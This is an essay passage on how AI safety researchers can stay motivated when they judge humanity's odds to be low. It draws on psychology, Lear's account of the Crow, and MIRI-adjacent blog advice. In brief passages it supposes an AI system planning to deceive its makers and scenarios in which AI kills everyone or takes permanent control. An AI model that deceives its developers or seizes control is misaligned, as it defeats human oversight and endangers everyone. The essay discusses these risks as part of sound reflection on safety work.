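Whether hope is needed is partly a question for psychologists. Smadar Cohen-Chen and Martijn van Zomeren ran three experiments on collective action, meaning what people do together to change society. They separated hope, which depends on seeing change as possible, from group efficacy, the belief that one's own group can bring the change about. In the first experiment, on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, hope was low, and strengthening people's belief in their group's efficacy did not make them more motivated to act. In another, on gun reform, strengthening that belief increased motivation only when the experimenters had also induced hope, according to Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action*.

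Experiments like these are better evidence about causes than surveys, because the experimenters changed people's beliefs themselves. They support the idea that telling people "we can do it together" is useless if those people think nothing can change. But they measured how willing people were to act, and many people who say they would join a march stay at home. They also don't test Chignell's premises very closely. To do that, psychologists would have to compare hopeful and despairing people who all put the chance of success at 3%, and see who was still working after several years.

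Correlational studies have found similar results. *Efficacy and Action* (Anspach and Draguljic, 2025) cites decades of findings that people who feel they have influence over events are more likely than fatalists to join collective action. However, activism could itself make people feel influential, and people with spare time and money may be more likely both to feel influential and to protest.

People can want to be hopeful and still not feel hope. *The Quest for Hope* reports on 429 Palestinians in the West Bank, surveyed in two waves. When they faced setbacks, they wanted to feel hope for social change, but only those who strongly believed in their group's power managed to feel it. Two waves can help show whether the belief or the hope came first, but some third factor may still explain both. If the pattern holds in AI safety, a discouraged researcher may gain more hope from working with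 a competent team than from trying to feel hopeful.

Some hopes make people less willing to act. *A Darker Side of Hope* (Hasan-Aslih, Pliskin and colleagues, 2019) found that hope for harmony with a more powerful group reduced disadvantaged people's intentions to take collective action. A 2016 paper by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, listed in Mindwise's *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?*, found that messages about progress in cutting carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to cut them. Both effects may also occur in AI safety. A researcher who hopes to stay on good terms with AI companies may be slow to campaign against them, and her supporters may relax after a promising round of talks between governments.

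In 2002, Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer distinguished between expecting a good outcome and having pleasant fantasies about it. They followed graduates looking for jobs, students with a crush on someone, undergraduates about to sit an exam and patients having hip replacements. People who expected to succeed tended to try harder and do better, while those with more positive fantasies tended to do worse.

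Both findings seem discouraging for the 3% researcher, because she doesn't expect success and might be tempted to daydream about it. But a strong student expects to pass her exam partly because she is strong, so her expectation may not be what helps her. The participants also had much more control over the outcome than the researcher does. The researcher's effort may depend on what she expects from the task in front of her. She might be 80% confident that her tests will work and still give humanity a 3% chance.

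The climate scientists the *Guardian* surveyed in 2024 are a closer match, because they work for decades on a problem they expect the world to handle badly. The newspaper contacted 843 lead authors and review editors of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and 380 replied. About 77% of them expected at least 2.5°C of warming, and only 6% thought the world would meet its 1.5°C target. Some described despair, and others said they were determined to go on.

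So experts can expect a target to be missed and keep working. The survey doesn't show how many others lost hope and stopped, because it sampled people who had written or edited major reports in recent years. These scientists were also in a somewhat different position from the researcher. The 6% is a share of respondents, not anyone's estimate of the chance of success, and missing 1.5°C still leaves 2°C to aim for.

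None of these studies included people who work on AI safety. They give some support to Chignell's view that many people need to see an outcome as possible before they will work for it, but they don't show that a person who already gives the outcome a 3% chance also needs to feel hopeful.

### Doing without hope

Some philosophers have thought people would be better off without hope. Seneca, the Roman Stoic, held that hope and fear both belong to an anxious mind that looks too far ahead, and advised people to attend to the present. The 3% researcher's job requires her to look ahead, but she could plan for the future without being in suspense about it. A more serious difficulty with his advice is that her fear comes from her evidence, which she would still have if she stopped hoping. She could end the suspense by becoming certain that humanity will fail, but she would be wrong to be certain,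 and she would probably stop working.

Friedrich Nietzsche called hope the worst of evils "because it prolongs the torments of man". He mainly meant religious hopes. About social change, he wrote that people may reasonably hope only if they believe that they and their allies are stronger "in heart and head" than the defenders of the existing order, and he thought people who believe this usually overestimate themselves. AI safety, a small field facing some of the world's richest companies, would probably fail this test. But he seems to be describing grounds for confidence, not hope. A researcher can hope for a treaty without believing that her side is stronger, since governments might change their minds for reasons that have nothing to do with her. Nietzsche is more persuasive about prolonged torment. Somebody could spend twenty miserable years in AI safety because success always seemed possible,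 when she would have been happier, and no less useful, as a doctor.

Albert Camus used the example of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a rock uphill forever and watch it roll back down. Sisyphus knows his labour is futile and hopes for nothing better, and Camus concludes that "one must imagine Sisyphus happy". Camus also distrusted hope for a great cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought social utopias tend to become dictatorial and hope distracts people from the pleasures of the life they have. A researcher who thinks she is saving eight billion people would benefit from some of this distrust, because it is easy to neglect a sick father or mislead a minister for a cause that size.

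But Sisyphus has only one rock and can't affect where it ends up, while the researcher can choose between projects, some of which help more than others. If she learned to be content with the effort alone, she would care less whether she had picked the right project. Camus admitted that living without hope is nearly impossible.

The American philosopher Thomas Hill defended a different kind of hopeless action in "Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence" (1979). He asked why someone might denounce a serious injustice when she expects her protest to do no good. He answered that speaking out lets her dissociate herself from the people responsible and stand with their victims, which can be worth doing for its own sake. Chignell groups him with philosophers who think standing with the good has symbolic value. This reason doesn't depend on the odds of success, so an employee who thinks her AI company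 is endangering everyone could resign and say why, even if she were sure the company would replace her within a week.

An obvious worry is that protesting would keep her conscience clear but leave other people worse off. If she stayed and kept quiet, she might be able to influence whether the company releases a dangerous model. Hill's argument works best when she has no such influence to lose, or when nobody can tell whether speaking or silence would do more good. At 3% she may still have some influence, so she has to consider what would be lost if she protested.

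Hill's reason also applies to only some of what people in AI safety do. It can justify signing an open letter or refusing a job, because those acts show others where a person stands. It gives a researcher little reason to spend a year fixing bugs in a set of tests, because almost nobody will see that work. To justify it, she has to think the tests might help.

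## Radical hope after the loss of a way of life

The hopes discussed so far are for things a person can describe, such as a cure, a treaty or humanity's survival. The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear asked what people can hope for after losing the ideas they used to judge whether a life was going well. His *Radical Hope* (2006) is about the Crow, who were nomadic hunters in what is now Montana and Wyoming, and their chief, Plenty Coups.

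By the 1880s the Crow had moved to a reservation, where the US government forbade them to fight other tribes and they could hardly hunt. Near the end of his life, Plenty Coups told his story to Frank Linderman, a Montana writer, but wouldn't say much about the years after the move. He said that once the buffalo were gone, his people lost heart and never recovered, and that "after this nothing happened."

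Much had happened to Plenty Coups, who had shown his crops at agricultural fairs and led delegations to Washington. Lear nonetheless asks what it would take for his remark that nothing happened to be true. According to Nader Chokr's 2007 review, also titled *Radical Hope*, Lear thinks that reading the remark as a description of how depressed Plenty Coups had been turns a claim about the world into a claim about his state of mind.

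### How the Crow lost their idea of success

Charles Taylor sets out Lear's answer in *The New York Review of Books* (2007). It goes roughly like this:

1. Nomadic hunters need the animals around them wherever they happen to be, so they have to make their rivals respect a boundary that keeps moving.
2. Crow warriors did this by "counting coups". A warrior would plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy, and then had to hold that ground or die there.
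3. The rest of Crow life revolved around hunting and war. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and people prayed mainly for success in war.
4. On the reservation a man could still push a stick into the ground, but there was no enemy to respect the boundary or cross it. He couldn't succeed at counting coups, and he couldn't fail at it either.
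5. The Crow had judged lives by such acts. Without them, they could no longer say what would make a life go well or badly, so nothing that happened to them mattered in the old way.

Lear illustrates the fourth step with a restaurant. If the kitchen runs out of buffalo, a customer can't have a buffalo burger, but she can order something else. If restaurants no longer exist, she can still say the same words, but she won't be ordering anything.

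Taylor adds that modern people find this kind of loss hard to imagine because their lives have many separate parts. A violinist who could never perform again would still have a marriage, a church or another way to earn money. A former Crow warrior might have children, but he could not teach them to be warriors, and he didn't know what else a father was for. Pretty Shield, a Crow woman, told Linderman, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand."

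Lear thinks any culture could lose its way of life. Adults teach the young which lives are possible but seldom how to manage if all those lives become impossible. He calls this the "blind spot of any culture" in a passage that The Marginalian's *Radical Hope* quotes.

### The chickadee dream

When Plenty Coups was about nine, he went into the mountains to seek a vision, as Crow boys did. He dreamed that the buffalo disappeared into a hole in the ground and that cattle came out in their place. Then a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except the one where the chickadee lived. The Crow thought of this small bird as a good listener that learned from the successes and failures of others.

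In *The Chickadee Dream*, Shuvera reports that Yellow-Bear, the wisest of the elders, took the dream to mean that the buffalo would vanish and white people would take control, but that the Crow might avoid the fate of other tribes if they listened as the chickadee did.

The Crow followed this advice. They did not fight the settlers but joined the US army against the Sioux and other rivals, and later took up farming. Plenty Coups urged young people to go to university, saying of the white man, "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again." In the early twentieth century he took Crow lawyers to Washington, where they successfully lobbied to keep control of large territories.

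None of them knew what sort of life this would lead to. Lear calls their hope radical because they hoped for "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is".

Plenty Coups could hope for a future he couldn't fully describe because he knew its outline. The Crow would survive, keep their land and flourish again as Crow, although he couldn't say what flourishing would consist of. In the meantime, he knew to watch other people and learn from them. Lear regards this hope as an extreme case of something ordinary, since people always long for goods they only partly understand. A couple who want a child, for instance, can't yet know most of what they will love about being parents.

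Sometimes people recognise such a good only when it arrives. Lear gives an example in the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, an interview about the book. Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, struggled for a year over how to design and present an exhibition of Crow art at the Field Museum in Chicago. At the celebration, one of the tribe's leaders told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear says Plenty Coups could never have imagined the phrase being used this way, but would have understood it if he had lived to hear it.

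This kind of hope could help the 3% researcher with her struggle to picture how people would live alongside a superintelligence that turned out well. Plenty Coups's example suggests that she doesn't have to picture it. She can hope that people will find a good way to live, whatever it turns out to be. But they have to survive to find it, and her hope for their survival is an ordinary hope for an outcome she can describe. The odds of that outcome are still 3%.

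### Telling courage from wishful thinking

A wishful thinker could also say that something good will come of a disaster, so Lear uses Aristotle's account of courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness to show that Plenty Coups was doing something better. The Crow had understood courage as holding the ground behind the stick, so Lear needs a broader idea that also applies away from the battlefield. In Taylor's explanation of this broader idea, a courageous person is not afraid to look at her situation. She pursues a good she doesn't fully understand, knowing that she may be wrong about it, and she stays watchful instead of lashing out.

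Hopefulness alone doesn't make someone courageous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle did not consider people courageous if they were hopeful only because they had been lucky before. Lear therefore has to show that Plenty Coups was responding to the facts.

Lear does this partly by comparing Plenty Coups with Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, who thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the US government. The Ghost Dance, which came from a dream of the holy man Wovoka, spread through many western tribes in the 1880s and 1890s. Its followers believed that dancing would get rid of the whites and bring back the buffalo. Sitting Bull supported it and Plenty Coups opposed it. Lear suggests that the two chiefs in a sense had the same dream. Both saw the ghosts of the buffalo, but Plenty Coups concluded that the buffalo had gone forever, and Sitting Bull that they were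 coming back.

Lear complains that the Sioux danced *instead* of taking practical steps. He thinks the ritual took over their lives, and calls this what Freud described as turning away from reality.

The comparison suggests asking whether a hopeful person has admitted what is gone and whether she is doing anything, apart from wishing, that could help. Plenty Coups did both. He accepted that the buffalo would not return, and although he had no love for the whites, he allied himself with the army because he saw no other way to keep the land.

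The 3% researcher can use the same checks. Suppose the talks between governments have collapsed, and she keeps refining her fifteen-year theory because her group has always worked on it and the work is comforting. That would be uncomfortably like the Ghost Dance as Lear describes it. If she admits that she no longer has fifteen years and looks for useful work she can do in two, she is closer to Plenty Coups.

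Lear also appeals to results, since he thinks the Crow arguably did better than they would have with any other strategy. This is weaker evidence, because people sometimes get lucky despite wishful thinking or lose despite seeing their situation clearly. Police killed Sitting Bull while trying to arrest him, but his death reflects the government's power more than how well he reasoned. And no one can know what would have happened if the Crow had fought.

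Reviewers disagree on how far Lear takes sides. Taylor reports that Lear didn't want to decide between Plenty Coups and Sitting Bull, while Chokr reads him as concluding that history vindicated Plenty Coups. Chokr doubts this conclusion and asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be recognisably Crow. Sitting Bull, like the protesters Thomas Hill defended, might also have had a good reason to refuse that didn't depend on winning.

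### Dreyfus, Sherman and Lear's reply

In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, Hubert Dreyfus (2009) argues that Lear confuses two kinds of loss. A man who loses the woman he loves still understands why he wanted to live with her, and he longs to have her back. A man who has fallen out of love can't understand what he saw in her, and would be embarrassed if she returned. For Dreyfus, a culture has collapsed only when its old way of life has become unintelligible, as the old love has for the second man.

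Dreyfus points out that Lear's restaurant doesn't illustrate this, because people could feel nostalgic for restaurants. A better example would be someone who built her life around buffalo burgers, then became a crusading vegetarian who can't conceive of anyone wanting one. When Plenty Coups buried his coup-stick in the grave of the unknown soldier, Dreyfus asks, did he mean that heroic fighting was no longer possible, or that he no longer understood why anyone would scalp people over territory?

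Lear replied in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that what breaks down is practical intelligibility, and that people overlook this when they treat the problem as one for theoretical reason. Plenty Coups could explain to Linderman what counting coups had been, but no Crow on the reservation could use the idea to decide what to do. If Lear means this kind of loss, the objection from nostalgia does not count against his view.

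He also seems to need this milder kind of loss. If the Crow had found their old life as baffling as an old infatuation, they would have had no reason to want it revived, and they would not have drawn on the chickadee, which came from their own tradition.

Nancy Sherman (2009) raises a different difficulty in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*. She observes that Lear takes the Crow's own point of view and asks how they should live, leaving aside what people owe one another. She then asks what it means for a nation to continue when its concepts and way of life are gone, and what it would mean for it to end.

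That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to survive *as Crow*. If nobody can say what would count as ceasing to be Crow, nobody can tell whether the hope has failed, and it is hard to plan around such a hope. Lear's best answer may be the remark to Sanders that the Crow themselves can decide later whether something new continues something old. This answer works only if there are still Crow people to decide.

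### Criticism of his use of the Crow

Lear says he is concerned less with what happened to the Crow than with a possibility that faces everybody. He was thinking partly of Americans who felt vulnerable after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Radical Hope*, an article in The Christian Century, Stanley Hauerwas and David Toole of Duke Divinity School object that his insights are "unwittingly parasitic upon genocide". They think he misses the irony of offering the Crow as a lesson to the culture that destroyed theirs.

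An AI researcher who compares herself with Plenty Coups invites the same objection, especially if a technology company pays her well. Webb (2025) applies Lear's idea to universities in *Radical hope and anti-anti-utopianism in the post-apocalyptic academy* but says he is not drawing a parallel with what the Crow went through, and she would be wise to add the same disclaimer.

The evidence is also thin. Toole notes in *Negotiating Evidence* that Plenty Coups spoke to Linderman through a translator, so Lear's argument starts from the precise meaning of four English words that Plenty Coups may not have chosen. Lear grants that he doesn't know what Plenty Coups meant. He was working out what the chief might have meant if he was saying something true.

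That is enough to show that radical hope is conceivable, but not that anyone has lived by it. Lear needs to show both to call Plenty Coups's hope a remarkable human accomplishment. Plenty Coups's decisions to ally with the army and to send young people to university are better evidence of his outlook than the four words are, though a shrewd leader with no hope might have made the same decisions.

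Lear later spoke about the book to a packed room at the Crow's tribal college. By his account, the audience mostly wanted practical advice. He had told them he was Jewish, and they asked how the Jews had survived.

### Mourning and absolute hope

In *Imagining the End* (2022), Lear turned to the end of humanity. *The Need for Mourning* (Franz, 2023) retells the book's opening, in which a young academic at a conference about human effects on the planet stood up, said "We will not be missed" and sat down, and the audience laughed. Lear heard despair in the joke. The people who laughed could imagine themselves handing out the punishment, though they would be the ones suffering it. They also forgot that extinction would leave nobody to miss anything or to find the punishment fitting.

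Lear recommends mourning instead. According to Pedro Franco's review of the book, Lear follows Freud in contrasting mourning with melancholia. A melancholic person reacts to loss with fury, while a mourner accepts that losses will keep coming and hopes to build something better each time. People learn to mourn well by imitating others they admire, and being grateful for what they had helps. This book is more about how to keep valuing the old good than about finding a new one, which was the subject of the earlier book.

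Franco worries that people who mourn in advance may stop acting too soon. He also points out that nobody can rebuild on a planet without people. Both points apply to the 3% researcher. She can grieve for her niece's future and still run her tests on Monday, but if she grieves as though the outcome were settled, she is treating a 97% chance as a certainty.

In the 1940s, the French philosopher Gabriel Marcel described a hope that could last even when the outcome was settled. He imagined an invalid who tells himself that all is lost if he isn't cured by a certain date. If the date passes without a cure, he is left with only despair, unless he comes to see that all is not lost even if he is never cured. Marcel called this absolute hope, because it doesn't depend on any particular result.

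Plenty Coups's hope was less secure than that of Marcel's invalid, since the Crow could have died out. The invalid can't lose his hope in this way, because it ultimately rests on trust in God. A religious researcher could have absolute hope even if they put the chance of success at 3%, or at 0%. For anyone else, it is hard to see what would remain if everybody died. A patient who dies leaves behind people he loved and projects that others can finish, but extinction would end those too. Taylor suspects that even radical hope may need faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience.

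### Extinction

Lear was writing about the end of a culture, so whether his idea applies to an AI catastrophe depends on what the catastrophe destroys. It applies least well to extinction. The Crow lost their way of life, but many of them lived, and a century later one of their leaders could tell Sanders what she had done. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to find a new good or recognise it, so radical hope offers the 3% researcher no comfort about extinction.

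Plenty Coups hoped that the Crow would flourish, not that the settlers would flourish on Crow land after the Crow were gone. Perhaps the AI systems themselves could go on to have good lives, and a person might hope for that, but it would be a different kind of hope from his.

### Survivors without control

Suppose the researcher splits her 97% chance of failure into an 80% chance of extinction and a 17% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI. The second outcome is much more like what happened to the Crow. People might still hold elections, but if the winners could no longer decide anything important, voting would be like planting a coup-stick on the reservation, because it would not count as choosing a government. Survivors could still hope for a good life of a kind they can't yet describe.

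Plenty Coups's method might not work for them, though. He expected the Crow to learn what the whites knew, and they did learn enough law to defend their land in Washington. People may be unable to learn what a superintelligence knows, and they may have nothing it wants. They would then be left hoping only that something good will emerge, and Webb asks how that differs from telling oneself that everything will be fine.

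At 17%, this outcome is nearly six times as likely as success, so the researcher might consider preparing for it, but it is hard to know what to preserve. If asked in 1850 which tradition most needed saving, the Crow might well have chosen counting coups, but the chickadee's habit of listening turned out to be more useful. Similarly, the researcher might do better to help people keep general abilities, such as learning and cooperating, than to protect any particular institution.

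Philosophers have applied Lear's idea to climate change, which most people also expect some humans to survive. In "Radical Hope for Living Well in a Warmer World" (2010), Allen Thompson argues that climate change will probably transform today's consumer culture and, with it, ideas of virtue. For instance, he expects people to care less about keeping nature free from human interference. Byron Williston took up the idea in "Climate Change and Radical Hope" (2012). In his later book *The Anthropocene Project*, he defends hope as one of three virtues, alongside justice and truthfulness.

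Radical hope may need the other two kinds. Rich people could tell themselves that humanity will find new ways to live well on a hotter planet, and use this as an excuse to keep heating it. The Crow couldn't have saved the buffalo by refusing to adapt, but people can still limit climate change and perhaps avoid losing control of AI. If researchers accept the loss of control too early, they may help cause it.

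S. J. Beard's *Existential Hope* (2025) comes closer to AI safety, because Beard worked for a decade at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In a review also titled *Existential Hope*, Cherry (2025) traces this hope to three qualities: courage in facing our problems, curiosity about how they work, and enough compassion to want a shared solution. Beard is wary of heroes and utopias, and argues that the forces threatening humanity are already harming the most vulnerable people. Plenty Coups hoped for a life after a disaster he could not prevent, whereas Beard's readers are supposed to try to prevent one. They can also do some good now by helping the people already being harmed, even if the larger effort fails.

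### A research field without an idea of success

AI safety researchers could also lose their idea of success while everyone is still alive. MIRI's change of direction in 2024 was closer to an ordinary defeat than to this kind of loss. Its leaders had stopped expecting a technical solution in time, but they could still say what one would have been. Similarly, a Crow warrior who died defending his stick had failed at something everyone understood.

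Researchers would suffer a deeper loss if their definition of success no longer applied. Suppose a group defines success as proving that an AI will pursue the goal its makers wrote into it, and companies then start to produce AI by training it without writing in a goal. The group could go on proving theorems, but no theorem could count as the proof they were looking for. They would have to find a new idea of success, without knowing in advance what it would be.

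Radical hope suits this case well, because the researchers survive and can recognise the new idea when they find it. They also lose far less than the Crow did. Like Taylor's violinist, they have families and other work they could do.

The universities Webb describes are a close comparison. He writes about academics who once understood their work in terms of intellectual freedom and the pursuit of truth, but now find it increasingly meaningless under market-minded management. He warns that radical hope can turn into wishful thinking, collaboration or mere endurance. Some academics, for instance, prove their commitment by taking on more marking and giving up more weekends.

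A safety researcher could go wrong in the same ways. Suppose she joins an AI company whose plans frighten her, trusting that once inside she will learn what work is useful now. Plenty Coups could say that he allied with the army to keep the land. If her goal is as definite, such as having a say in whether the company releases a dangerous model, she can check every year whether she still has that say. But if she trusts only that something good will come of her being there, she may not notice when she has lost hope and is just going along with the company's plans.

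## How AI researchers have proposed to work under pessimism

People who work on AI safety have given each other plenty of advice about how to keep going, mostly in blog posts. *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes someone who wants humanity to survive, thinks nothing she can do would make that likely, and can't work hard for an unlikely goal. To stay motivated, she could change her psychology, which would be ideal but is very hard, or change her beliefs or her goal.

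The post uses "hope" for the change of belief, which philosophers would call optimism. A milder option is for her to keep her goal and beliefs and change only the premises she plans from.

### Changing the goal

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had a new "Death With Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The date left readers unsure how seriously to take this. A colleague at MIRI explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and the last answer were jokes. The title was a joke because MIRI had adopted no such strategy. In the last answer, Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" to an anxious reader who asks whether the whole post is an April Fool's joke.

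That answer lets readers who can't bear the message disbelieve it, which is strange in a post that argues against self-deception. But Yudkowsky soon adds that the dignified way to choose between the two views is to work out which is true.

Yudkowsky says people gain "dignity" by improving humanity's chance of survival, however slightly, not by accepting death calmly. Suppose researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks find signs that a new system is planning to deceive its makers, but the managers go ahead anyway and everyone dies. Yudkowsky thinks this is better than dying without anyone having looked. He also expects to be wrong about some things, and if the problem turns out to be easier than he expects, people who have already built the tools can use them.

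He proposed the new goal partly for motivation. Someone who thinks the chance of survival is almost zero could double it and it would still be almost zero, but if she aims at dignity, she can make progress this month. *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* adds that changing her goal distorts her plans less than changing her beliefs would, since false beliefs about AI lead to bad predictions and silly decisions. It likens the new goal to trying to try, which is roughly what Bratman's video-game player intends.

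Soares recommended a similar trick in 2014, in *Dark Arts of Rationality*. He imagines a young woman who wants to be a rock star and practises the sitar only for fame. She cuts corners, and her songs are trite. If she came to love making music for its own sake, she would practise constantly and be more likely to become famous. Soares calls changing one's goals in this way "goal-hacking".

A person can change her goal in this way without believing anything false, but the substitute goal may stop serving the original one. A researcher who wants to go down fighting may start to prefer brave, conspicuous projects to dull ones that help more. She can guard against this by asking from time to time whether the substitute still serves the original, as one of Soares's readers says he does.

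The phrase "dying with dignity" also puts some people off. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, complains that it makes him picture a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. Another objector wanted a wonderful future and doubted he would work nearly as hard for dignity.

A reader who replied to Ladish gave a better reason for the substitute goal than morale. When every plan seems to leave humanity with a 0% chance, people can't rank plans by their chance of success, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified. Similarly, a programmer who can't find the bugs can still tidy up the code. The 3% researcher needs this help less, because her odds are high enough that she can tell a project that adds 0.6 percentage points from one that adds 1.5.

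### Counting progress in log odds

Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

log odds = log₂(chance of success ÷ chance of failure)

On a log-odds scale, a 50% chance is 0 bits and a 3% chance is about −5 bits. Doubling the odds always adds one bit, so a small rise in probability from a low starting point can count for more than a large rise from a high one.

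| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.58 |

This scale suits people who expect progress to come in many steps. Starting from 3%, one added bit gives 5.8%, and four more give 11%, 20%, 33% and 50%. The last bit adds about six times as many percentage points as the first, but humanity would not reach 50% without the earlier ones, so whoever adds the first bit can fairly feel that she has done as much as whoever adds the last.

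However, bits are a poor measure of a single contribution's value. The 3% researcher's contribution saves the same expected number of lives whether the chance of success is 3% or 50%, but in bits it is nearly nine times as large at 3%.

She could make a worse mistake if she is unsure how hard the problem is. Suppose she has 90% credence in a grim case, where humanity's chance is 0.1%, and 10% credence in an easy case, where it is 50%. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%. Project A would double the chance in the grim case, and project B would raise the chance in the easy case to 60%.

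| | Grim case | Easy case | Average gain in bits | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0.1% | 50% | 0 | 5.09% |
| Project A | 0.2% | 50% | 0.90 | 5.18% |
| Project B | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06 | 6.09% |

If she averages the bits, project A looks about fifteen times as good as project B. But project A adds only 0.09 percentage points to the overall chance, while project B adds 1.

She mistakenly converts each case to bits before averaging, so a doubling counts as a full bit even when the starting chance is tiny. If she combines the two cases into one overall chance before converting to bits, project A gains 0.03 bits and project B gains 0.27. Log odds always rise when the chance rises, so both scales rank overall chances the same way.

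Averaging bits would also give her a reason to avoid learning things. Suppose an experiment could show her which of her two pictures of AI is right, the one that gives success a 1% chance or the one that gives it 11%. She would end up at −6.6 bits with probability 80% and at −3.0 bits with probability 20%, an average of −5.9. She is at −5.0 now, so the experiment seems to set humanity back 0.9 bits. Yet learning the odds of survival doesn't lower them, and the answer might help her choose a project.

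Defenders of log odds compare the researcher to a gambler. A gambler who expects to place many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling his money, because a loss would leave him with nothing to bet. He does better by staking a fraction of his money each time. Likewise, people who expect many more chances to multiply humanity's odds should value each small multiplication and avoid risking all of the odds they already have. On this defence, the researcher measures her daily progress in bits, or doublings of the odds, but still aims to raise the probability of success in the long run. However, if she is confident that several more doublings are coming, she should already put the chance of success well above 3%.

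Yudkowsky himself seems to have used plain probability to decide how hard to work. He writes that he fought hardest when humanity's chance seemed closer to 50%, since effort matters most there, and that he now tries a little less hard. Measured in bits, the same proportional improvement in the odds would have counted equally whatever the starting odds. So bits may help the researcher's morale, but she should choose projects by their effect on the overall chance.

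Decision theorists also disagree about whether every percentage point of probability is worth the same. Stefánsson (2020), in *Gambling with Death*, argues that standard expected utility theory is too strict in requiring that it is. Someone might reasonably care more about going from no chance to 1% than from 50% to 51%. Project A would still be the worse choice, because anyone who wants humanity to survive should prefer an overall chance of 6.09% to one of 5.18%.

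### Changing the premises of planning

Ladish agrees with Yudkowsky's aim but wants a better framing for it. His phrase, "playing to your outs", comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. An *out* is something that could still let a losing player win, such as drawing a particular card. Ladish advises a player who is far behind to identify her outs and play for one of them, because she will almost certainly lose if she only tries to limit the damage.

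Suppose a card player will draw one more card from a deck of twenty, and only one of them can win her the game. That card works only if she still has a certain creature on the table. She should protect the creature, even though she has only a 5% chance of drawing the card, because if she draws any other card, she loses whatever she does. Bratman's soldier reasons the same way when he plans his tour of the battlefield.

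AI safety researchers don't have a list of their outs, the developments that could still avert catastrophe. Ladish says he knows of none at present. He works on things an out would probably require, and he thinks playing to your outs may mean spending most of your time looking for them. That could include searching for new alignment methods, very talented researchers or policies that would give researchers more time.

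Several of his readers thought the frame would mislead people anyway. One wanted everyone who adopts it to imagine somebody screaming at them that they will never know all their outs. For example, a researcher might decide that only a public scandal can stop AI development and leak a company's safety data. If she is wrong, she may have destroyed the trust that a treaty needed. A hundred people each pursuing a different out could also easily interfere with each other.

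The frame also leaves out the downsides of a plan. In a card game, any win is better than any loss, so a player who is far behind may sacrifice everything else for a tiny chance of winning. With AI risk, a painful measure could be worth taking if it raised humanity's chance of success by two percentage points, but not if the gain were only 0.02 points.

Yudkowsky's post warns against a similar way of thinking, in which people with a clever scheme tell themselves that everyone will die if it can't work, so they may as well assume it will. He objects that they seldom stop at one assumption. Suppose a researcher assumes that governments will agree on a pause, that the companies will obey it, and that her alignment method will then work. If each has a 20% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so she is planning for a world she should consider very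 unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks a person could justify at most one such assumption in her life.

He also expects that if people survive, it will be because of a surprise nobody had counted on. He thinks those who kept working on the situation as it really was will have the resources and judgement to use that surprise, while those who assumed a particular miracle will probably have spent their resources on it. He claims that a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance in a complicated, untested field really has none, because bad surprises far outnumber good ones in such fields. Bad surprises are a reason to lower the 40%, perhaps by a lot, but he doesn't show that they reduce it to zero.

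Ladish accepts the warning, but he thinks someone may work on one part of a plan even if the other parts are unlikely to go right, since any plan that saves humanity will probably need several things to go right. A researcher can spend her career on the technical problem without assuming that governments will show restraint, as long as she still multiplies by the 6% chance of restraint when she compares projects.

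The same distinction applies to project B. Someone who chooses it will work on what would help in the easy case while giving that case only 10% of the weight, so a colleague would be wrong to accuse her of living in a comfortable fantasy. Suppose project C would raise the chance of success in the easy case to 60.5% but remove the last 0.1% chance in the grim case. Someone who assumed the easy case would prefer C, but someone who weighed both cases would keep B, because the overall chance of success is 6.09% with B and 6.05% with C.

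Playing to one's outs is therefore a form of acceptance, and it doesn't have to involve self-deception. One of Ladish's readers suspected "some subtle denial" in the phrase, as though he were putting off feeling something. Ladish says he has stopped letting the odds determine his mood and that imagining a glorious future gets him up in the morning. If he still reports the same odds, he is doing something like what Pettit calls cognitive resolve, and is also directing his attention as Chignell recommends.

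Two other replies suggest that it may matter when a person adopts the frame. One person had needed a period of mourning in 2017 but didn't want to mourn hour by hour while working. Another preferred Yudkowsky's frame because people who come to terms with death early may be less likely to panic when AI becomes impossible to ignore, which is when a last opportunity might appear.

### Changing beliefs

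In *Dark Arts of Rationality*, Soares defended the deliberate use of false beliefs. He argued that people can't simply decide to be motivated, and that some beliefs he knew to be false made him work harder. His milder method was *intentional compartmentalization*, relying on a belief in some situations while keeping it out of the rest of one's thinking.

In one compartment, he was certain that nothing was beyond his grasp. He went there when a technical subject overwhelmed him, though outside it he thought it moderately probable that he could eventually understand any idea a human had ever had. In another, his willpower never ran out. He knew this was false, but when he felt tired while studying, he repeated it to himself and often found that he could continue. He still stopped when he was really exhausted.

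Most of this is acceptance, though Soares called it "local belief". He chose the premises himself, could say which ones were false, and told his readers to keep checking them against their real beliefs. By this standard he wasn't deceiving himself as long as he kept the two sets of beliefs separate. His readers discussed how to do that, and one suggested wearing an amulet while using the local beliefs. The 3% researcher could take the amulet off before deciding what to work on next, which would at least give her a clear signal to stop assuming that her problem is solvable.

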